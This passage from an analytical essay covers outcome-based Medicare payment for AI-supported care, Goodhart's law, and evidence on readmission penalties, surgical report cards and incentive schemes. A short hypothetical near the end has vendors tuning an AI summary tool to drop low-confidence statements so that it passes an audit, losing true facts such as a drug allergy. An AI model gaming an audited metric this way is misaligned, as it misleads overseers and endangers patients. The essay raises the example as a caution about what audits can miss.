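CMS argues that paying for outcomes avoids dictating how care is delivered. Under ordinary fees, a new service needs central approval before anyone can bill for it, which can take a long time. An ACCESS participant can replace a phone call with an app, or one AI model with another, without waiting for a new billing code. CMS's argument is strong when the technology changes every few months.

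Paying for outcomes also puts some of the risk of a useless tool on the organisation that chose it. Under ACCESS, if an app sends thousands of reminders and nobody's blood pressure falls, the organisation can lose half of its payment. It keeps the other half as long as it delivers and reports care.

The greatest benefit for monitoring may be the data. Participants must report measurements when a patient enrols, about every three months after that, and at the end of the year. CMS will publish risk-adjusted results for each organisation. Few hospitals collect outcomes this regularly for their AI tools. However, these results cover the whole service, so an organisation still has to check the AI separately.

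### Objections on rates and readiness

The musculoskeletal and behavioural health rates come to $15 a month, or $180 a year. If a clinician's time costs $120 an hour, that pays for 90 minutes a year, with nothing left for software or administration. Companies that automate most of the work may manage on this, but a practice that relies on clinicians probably can't. Withholding half the payment makes it harder still, because Medicare's monthly payments for a patient stop after six months and the organisation has to fund the rest of the year's care.

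PHTI's participants warned that low payment rates for AI-supported care may lead providers to avoid it or offer it only where it is profitable. They wanted rates that start high enough to encourage adoption and fall as costs drop. Doctors' practices may also have less to invest next year because CMS cut physician pay for 2027 more deeply than it first proposed (Landi, 2026, *CMS finalizes steeper Medicare physician pay cuts for 2027*).

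The second objection is that providers aren't ready. Barr (2026), in *VBC Risk Is Outpacing Provider Readiness, CMS Must Act*, argues that CMS is adding financial risk faster than many practices and health systems can build the data systems to manage it, and cites ACCESS as one example. ACCESS participants must send results to CMS through a software connection and share updates with each patient's other doctors. A small practice may have to buy the systems to do this, while a digital health company may have built its business around them.

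Small practices also face more risk from chance. If each patient has a 55% chance of success and 40 patients finish in a six-month assessment period, there is about a one in five chance that fewer than half will succeed. The sliding scale limits the loss, because 19 successes out of 40 would still earn 95% of the full payment.

Most providers also deal with several insurers, each with its own rules, and PHTI points out that redesigning care for only some patients is impractical. *CMS extends ACCESS model to more chronic conditions* (Landi, 2026) reports that CMS officials hope other payers will adopt similar terms. Wider adoption would make the investment easier to justify, but payment that arrives after the results does little for a rural or safety-net hospital that can't afford the first year.

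## What happens to a measure when money or permission depends on it

A provider whose income depends on a score can raise it by improving care, choosing different patients, or recording the same patients differently. Earlier payment and reporting schemes produced some real improvement, but also a good deal of patient selection and altered recording. Much of this distortion required no cheating, because it came from changes in paperwork and billing rules.

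### Goodhart's law and unmeasured work

In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. The usual wording today is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of four ways this can happen. The hospital examples below are hypothetical.

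| Type | How the measure fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure contains error, so picking the best score partly picks luck | A hospital buys the tool that did best in a small trial |
| Extremal | The measure tracks the goal in the usual range but not beyond it | Lowering blood pressure helps until older patients begin to faint |
| Causal | The measure and the goal go together, but changing one doesn't change the other | Careful doctors write longer notes, so a manager demands longer notes |
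| Adversarial | Someone games the measure | A clinic turns away patients who are unlikely to improve |

The damage can be mild or severe. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure M as the true goal G plus an error ξ:

M = G + ξ

If the errors in the scores follow a normal distribution, the top scorers are better than average, though by less than their scores suggest. But if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme quality, higher scores among the top scorers go with worse true performance. A clinic that reports 99% success because its software drops the failures will outrank good clinics that count theirs. Payers should therefore check the best results as carefully as the worst.

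Goodhart's law concerns the measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied what happens to the work that nobody measures. In a simplified version of their model, which leaves out the worker's dislike of risk, a worker divides effort between a measured task (t₁) and an unmeasured one (t₂):

Worker's gain = fixed pay + α₁t₁ + α₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂)

α₁ and α₂ are the bonuses per unit of effort on the first and second tasks, and C is the worker's cost of effort, which depends only on the total. Moving one unit of effort from the second task to the first leaves the cost unchanged and raises pay by α₁ − α₂. An employer who can't measure the second task can't pay a bonus for it, so α₂ is zero, and any bonus for the first task draws effort away from the second. If the employer needs both tasks done, a fixed wage can be the best contract, even when the first task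 is easy to measure and workers respond strongly to bonuses.

Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of teachers who may neglect their pupils' curiosity and creative thinking when their pay depends on test scores. A nurse whose ward earns a bonus for prompt sepsis antibiotics has the same reason to spend less time on a patient's pain or confusion. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do some useful work on a fixed wage and that the tasks compete for their time. A bonus does less harm when one conversation with a patient serves both tasks.

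### Meeting a target without making anyone healthier

If a payer requires 50% of a clinic's patients to reach their health target and 46 of 100 do, the clinic falls short. If it had never enrolled ten patients who were unlikely to improve, and who didn't, its result would have been 46 of 90, or 51%. The clinic would have met the requirement without making anyone healthier, and those ten patients would have lost whatever help it could have given them.

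How much the clinic gains depends on the payment formula. If the payer gave $288 per patient for reaching the threshold and half of that for missing it, leaving out the ten would raise the clinic's income from $14,400 to $25,920. Under the sliding scale in Medicare's ACCESS programme, a clinic at 46% already earns 92% of the full amount, so leaving them out would lower its income slightly, from $26,496 to $25,920. The clinic would still gain overall if caring for the ten cost more than $576, or about $58 each for the year, as most real care does. The sliding scale therefore removes most of the incentive to chase the threshold, but clinics still have a reason to avoid patients who cost money and don't improve.

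The second example needs no selection by the clinic at all. A blood-pressure reading is a patient's usual level plus a fluctuation from stress, a full bladder or chance, so patients who enrol after one high reading tend to have a lower one next time. Statisticians call this regression to the mean:

Expected second reading = population average + r × (first reading − population average)

Here r is the share of the variation between readings that comes from lasting differences between people. Suppose the average systolic pressure is 130, people's usual levels have a standard deviation of 15 points, and single readings fluctuate around them with a standard deviation of 10. Then r is 225 ÷ 325, or 0.69. Patients who enter with a reading of 160 should average about 151 at the next reading without any treatment. If success means a fall of 15 points, about a third of such patients will succeed by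 chance.

Better measurement fixes most of this. If the clinic averages four readings taken on different days at the start, and does the same at the end, only about 4% of untreated patients who start at 160 will appear to succeed. Subtracting the improvement in a control group also works.

### Penalties for readmission

The most closely studied American scheme is the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, which Congress created in 2010. Since October 2012 Medicare has cut payments to hospitals where more patients than expected return within 30 days of discharge. The program initially covered heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. The maximum penalty rose from 1% of a hospital's Medicare payments to 3%. Readmissions fell, mostly between the law's passage and the first penalties.

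A good part of the fall came from a change in record keeping. To compare hospitals fairly, Medicare adjusts for how sick their patients are, roughly as follows:

Risk-adjusted rate = average rate × (actual readmissions ÷ expected readmissions)

If 230 of a hospital's 1,000 patients return, the model predicts 230 returns, and the average rate is 23%, the hospital's adjusted rate is also 23%. If the hospital then records more of its patients' other illnesses, the model may predict 250 returns. The adjusted rate would fall to 21.2%, although the same 230 patients returned.

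Something like this happened across the country in January 2011, when most hospitals moved to a new claim format with room for 25 diagnoses instead of nine or ten. In *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions*, Ody, Msall and colleagues (2019) found that 81% of admissions in November 2010 listed nine or ten diagnoses, and that two months later 70% listed eleven or more. When they counted only the first nine diagnoses on each claim, the extra decline in readmissions after the law passed shrank by 48%. Another analysis, described in the University of Michigan's *Hospital readmission reduction*, attributed 63% of the reduction to coding. Secondary diagnoses rose by 39% at hospitals that faced penalties and by 20% at hospitals that didn't.

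Ody and colleagues favour a more mundane explanation than gaming for the second comparison. Medicare's risk scores rely mainly on diagnoses from the year before admission, so a hospital that wanted to inflate them would have had to start long before the patient arrived. The Michigan researchers couldn't tell whether hospitals were exaggerating or had previously recorded too little, but the effect is the same for anyone using the figures to judge care.

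The count also missed some returning patients whom hospitals kept for "observation", which counts as outpatient care even though it may involve the same ward and doctors as an admission. Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays*, analysed 8.9 million hospital stays from 2009 to 2015. By Medicare's definition, readmission rates for the three penalised conditions fell by 1.48 percentage points, 0.35 points more than for conditions without penalties. When the researchers counted observation stays both as first visits and as returns, the fall was 0.66 points, which was 0.10 points less than for conditions without penalties, a statistically insignificant difference.

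This isn't good evidence that hospitals were hiding readmissions. Observation stays also increased for conditions that carried no penalty, from 14.1% to 21.3% of stays, and other Medicare rules were encouraging hospitals to use them at the time. But an outcome measure that ignores a growing share of care will drift whether or not anyone is gaming it. As of 2025, the readmission measure still excluded observation stays and emergency visits, according to *Emergency Department and Observation Revisits and the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program* (Pyakuryal, Pudasainee and colleagues, 2025).

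The more serious worry is that hospitals refused beds to people who needed them. *Assessment of Hospital Readmissions From the Emergency Department* (Hsuan, Carr and colleagues, 2020) studied 9.9 million patients and linked the programme to a 1.4% decrease in readmissions when discharged patients came back to an emergency department. The decrease was 1.2% among those whose condition would usually call for admission.

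Researchers disagree about whether more patients died. *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues, 2018) compared 8.3 million hospital stays across four periods from 2005 to 2015. After the penalties began, deaths within 30 days of discharge rose faster than before, by an extra 0.25 percentage points for heart failure and 0.40 for pneumonia. Most of the increase was among people who died without returning to hospital, as would be expected if hospitals were turning patients away. But deaths within 45 days of admission did not increase significantly.

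Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality*, used similar data and found no change in the monthly trend in deaths after discharge, either when Congress announced the programme or when the penalties started. Deaths from heart failure after discharge had been rising since 2007, three years before the law. For pneumonia, deaths in hospital fell from 5.3% to 4.0% between 2006 and 2014 while deaths after discharge rose from 7.6% to 8.6%, and the total stayed at about 13.2%. Some patients who would previously have died in hospital may have died after discharge instead. This would also explain why Wadhera and colleagues saw a rise when they counted deaths from discharge but not when they counted from admission. The evidence doesn't establish that the penalties killed people, but it does show that a safety measure can easily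 mislead if it starts at a point that hospitals can move.

Some evidence suggests that the penalties worked. Medicare later added hip and knee replacements to the programme. *Comparison of Hospital Readmission After Total Hip and Total Knee Arthroplasty* reports that unadjusted readmissions after these operations fell from 4.8% to 4.1% between 2010 and 2015, while those after spinal surgery, which carried no penalty, fell only from 7.4% to 7.3%. Hoffman and Yakusheva (2020), in *Association Between Financial Incentives in Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, found that among 2,823 hospitals, those with more money at stake had larger falls in excess readmissions from 2016 to 2019, while those with none at stake had increases. Regression to the mean could explain some of that pattern, since the hospitals that face penalties already have unusually high rates. *Association between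 Medicare's Hospital Readmission Reduction Program and readmission rates across hospitals*, however, found no larger improvement at hospitals that depended more on Medicare patients.

MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, concluded that the programme reduced readmissions without raising mortality. It accepts that coding explains part of the improvement, but notes that hospitals were also admitting fewer mild cases, so some of the rise in recorded illness was real. Ody and colleagues allow for either no effect or a system-wide reduction about half as large as earlier estimates. A modest benefit seems most likely, though it is uncertain how much of it the penalties caused.

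### Surgeons, family doctors and sepsis

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery in 1990, and later published rates for individual surgeons. No money depended directly on these rates, but they could affect a surgeon's reputation. Risk-adjusted mortality fell from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992, according to *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, and both weak and strong providers improved.

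These figures cover only the patients who had surgery. Suppose 800 low-risk patients have a 2% chance of dying in surgery and 200 high-risk patients have a 10% chance. If surgeons operate on all of them, 36 die, or 3.6%. If they refuse half of the high-risk patients, 26 of 900 die, or 2.9%, and the report card improves. But if 15 of the 100 refused patients die without surgery, total deaths rise from 36 to 41.

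Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) designed *Is More Information Better?* to detect this. They used national data on older Medicare patients from 1987 to 1994 to compare New York and Pennsylvania, which both published results in report cards, with other states. Besides bypass patients, they followed everyone admitted with a heart attack, because surgeons can't choose who has one. The report cards shifted surgery towards healthier patients. They also helped match sicker patients with suitable hospitals, but on balance costs rose and outcomes got worse, especially for the sickest. The researchers describe these as short-run effects. In an earlier survey they cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

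The harm doesn't always occur. Kelham, Wragg and Jones (2019), in *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes*, note that reviews find mostly positive effects of public reporting on outcomes, although individual studies vary widely. In *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes*, patients whose hearts were failing to pump enough blood got mechanical heart support less often in states with public reporting, and they died in hospital more often. But the difference in deaths was not significant among those who had also had a heart attack.

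Britain's Quality and Outcomes Framework, which began in 2004, pays family doctors for meeting targets such as blood-pressure control. It lets them exclude patients from the calculation, for example if a patient refuses treatment or already takes the highest dose they can tolerate. Without exclusions, a doctor might push a frail patient's blood pressure too low to earn a payment. Doran and colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2008 that English practices excluded a median of 5.3% of patients, and excluded more from targets that required treatment or a result than from routine checks. The median is modest, since a clinic with 46 successes in 100 patients would reach only 48% by excluding five of the others. So letting doctors exclude patients for stated reasons, and counting how often they do, may be safer than forcing them to choose between a bad score and turning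 the patient away.

Researchers could also test Holmstrom and Milgrom's prediction on the British scheme. Campbell and colleagues followed 42 English practices and published their results in the same journal in 2009. Care for asthma and diabetes improved faster after the payments began, which counts in favour of incentives. By 2007 the improvement had slowed, and aspects of care that earned no payment had declined for patients with asthma or heart disease.

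The American sepsis measure, SEP-1, scores hospitals on whether staff complete a set of steps on time, including a lactate test, blood cultures and antibiotics. It started in October 2015 as a reporting requirement, and Medicare later tied payment to it. In a 2021 paper in JAMA Network Open, Rhee and colleagues studied 117,510 patients at 114 hospitals. Lactate testing rose from 55% of patients in late 2013 to 77% in late 2017, with a jump when the measure began. The share who died in hospital or left for hospice care stayed at about 20%. An AI alert that raises SEP-1 scores may therefore earn a hospital money without saving lives, so hospitals that buy one should also track deaths.

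### Where AI could make the distortion worse

Researchers have already observed with older software that better record keeping makes patients look sicker. The other effects described below are mostly predicted from the incentives, and nobody has yet measured how much they distort results in hospitals that use AI.

*Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity* found that recorded severity rose modestly after hospitals earned federal incentives for adopting health information technology, mainly for conditions that carried readmission penalties. An AI scribe that listens to every consultation can list far more diagnoses than a tired doctor. Mehmet Oz, who runs Medicare, predicted in September 2026 that AI would "turbocharge" billing and raise costs in the short term (Hughes, 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them,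 Oz says*).

Even if the extra diagnoses are all true, they would make a hospital with a scribe look better than an equally good hospital without one. They can also distort a hospital's evaluation of its other tools. If a hospital introduces a scribe and a sepsis alert in the same month, the scribe will raise the number of deaths the risk model predicts, risk-adjusted mortality will fall, and the hospital may credit the alert. One way to avoid this is to adjust only for facts the scribe can't change, such as age, vital signs and blood results on arrival.

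**Choosing patients and practices.** A model that predicts which patients will benefit from a programme also predicts which ones won't. The clinic in the earlier example would have had to guess which ten patients to leave out, and AI could make that guess much more accurate. In Medical Economics' *Optimization or cherry-picking?* (2026), physician Robert Resnik says companies that manage accountable care organisations could similarly use AI to recruit practices that already save money and avoid those that need help. When a network of 12 clinics that Resnik helped lead looked for a new partner, almost every company proposed splitting the clinics among several organisations to increase returns. This is one doctor's experience, and it doesn't show that the companies used AI.

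Some companies already sell clinical tools together with the software that evaluates them. Under outcome-aligned payment, the same company could also treat the patient, collect the readings and send them to the payer. It could then make its results look better without falsifying any readings. For example, its app could ask patients with a high reading to rest and try again, then submit the lowest of three. If single readings fluctuate with a standard deviation of 10 points, the lowest of three will average about 8 points below the patient's usual level, which is over half of a 15-point target.

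*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty with self-driving cars. The operator has the most complete data on mileage and failures, so outsiders struggle to evaluate the cars without its help, but it also has an interest in the result. The paper adds that data collected for monitoring don't automatically support comparisons, because operators differ in where they drive and what they report. A payer that ranks AI vendors by the vendors' own dashboards would have the same problem.

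**Tuning to the audited metric.** Suppose a hospital renews its contract for AI summaries only if the rate of unsupported statements stays below 2%. A typical summary has 20 statements, one of them unsupported, for a rate of 5%. The vendor can make the software leave out the six statements with the lowest confidence scores. If the unsupported one is among them, the rate falls to zero, but the summary also loses five true statements, one of which could be a drug allergy. An engineer who keeps whichever version has the best audit score will produce this result without intending to. The same thing can happen with a fixed set of test cases, since each round of tuning fits the software more closely to those cases and makes the test results a poorer guide to how it performs on new patients.

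CMS proposes to let AI tools with good results work under less supervision, but a good average can conceal rare, serious harm. Suppose an AI tool treats 100,000 patients and cuts the rate of ordinary complications from 5% to 4%, sparing 1,000 people, but also causes ten deaths through an unusual drug interaction. Any overall score will favour the tool, and perhaps it should. But one extra check might prevent the ten deaths, and nobody will add it unless somebody finds those deaths. A reviewer would have to read about 30,000 randomly chosen charts for a 95% chance of seeing even one. Lin and colleagues make the same point about driving, where researchers need hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate a difference in severe crashes. Before reducing review, a hospital should search for specific dangers, such as known drug interactions, and investigate every unexpected death among the tool's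 patients.

### Testing the remedies

Independent measurement addresses the conflict of interest most directly. For blood pressure, a payer could send a random tenth of patients to an outside clinic for their final reading. If each visit cost $40, this would add $4 per enrolled patient, a small amount compared with the $360 paid for a year's care. If the outside readings averaged 8 points higher than the company's, the payer would know something was wrong. Hospital AI is harder to check independently because an outsider may need the vendor's logs to reconstruct what the tool did. Lin and colleagues recommend openness about definitions and data access, and independent replication where possible.

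Independent evaluators also make mistakes. MedPAC originally reported that readmissions had fallen from 16.7% in 2010 to 15.0% in 2016. It later found that it had missed patients who returned after the end of the fiscal year, and corrected the second figure to 15.6%. The error accounted for more than a third of the apparent improvement. MedPAC published the correction itself, which a company with a bonus at stake might have been slower to do.

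Random chart audits are good at finding false records. If 5% of a provider's reported successes are false, an auditor who checks 60 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one. But audits deter cheating only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. Under ACCESS, one more success can be worth $576 to an organisation below the threshold. If auditors check one record in 50 and take back only the gain on each false record they catch, cheating is still profitable. The fine would have to exceed $28,800 for each false record caught. Applying the sample's error rate to the whole payment would be simpler and probably fairer. Auditors also can't find the ten patients the clinic never enrolled, because those patients have no charts to sample. To detect selection, the payer has to compare the people who enrolled with everyone who was eligible.

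Hospitals can use safety measures that carry no payment to detect problems that the paid measures miss. Khera and colleagues used mortality this way, as a "balancing measure" for readmissions. A hospital that rewards fewer transfers to intensive care could track deaths and cardiac arrests on ordinary wards. Staff have less reason to distort these figures because no bonus depends on them. But on Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, staff also have less reason to attend to them, so someone has to act when the figures get worse.

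MedPAC would instead tie payment to more measures. It considers the readmission incentive too large, and has proposed a single programme in which readmissions, mortality and patient experience carry equal weight. This would spread attention more evenly, but it would also turn the balancing measures into targets. A reasonable compromise is to pay for a few broad outcomes, keep the payments fairly small, and leave some safety measures out of the payment formula.

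Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing the work. If one person does the easily measured tasks and another does the rest, the employer can pay the first by results and the second a fixed wage. A hospital could pay a vendor by how quickly it delivers scan results while keeping radiologists on salary. The division fails if the two jobs overlap, for example if the radiologists have to correct the vendor's rushed results.

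Comparison groups let evaluators subtract changes that would have happened anyway, but comparing percentage points can mislead when the groups start at different rates. If every hospital's readmission rate falls by 5%, a rate of 20% drops by 1 percentage point and a rate of 10% drops by half a point. If only the hospitals that started at 20% faced penalties, a researcher comparing percentage points would wrongly credit the penalties with a half-point benefit. Ody and colleagues found that the penalised group's advantage was no longer distinguishable from zero once they corrected for both coding and different starting rates. Random assignment avoids this problem by making the groups start out alike, provided evaluators also count patients who were offered the programme but never joined.

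None of these checks works well if staff hide their mistakes. If a hospital loses money for every AI error that its staff report, the easiest way to improve its score is to report fewer errors. In a survey of heart and chest surgeons cited in *The Effect of Feedback on Surgeon Performance*, 90% said that hospitals should collect individual surgeons' results but not publish them. Surgeons have an obvious interest in keeping their results private. But *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes how surgeons tracked their own results and reviewed complications together for decades before public reporting began, and how hospitals in Michigan have used shared data to find and fix problems.

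Patients and payers also need to know which hospitals do badly, so protecting everything would go too far. In Britain, pressure to publish surgeons' results grew after an inquiry into heart surgery at a hospital in Bristol called for an end to the profession regulating itself. A hospital could keep individual error reports confidential and free of financial penalty while publishing death rates and serious complications. It should still have to tell patients when they have been seriously harmed, and it shouldn't be able to use confidential reporting to keep a dangerous tool in service.
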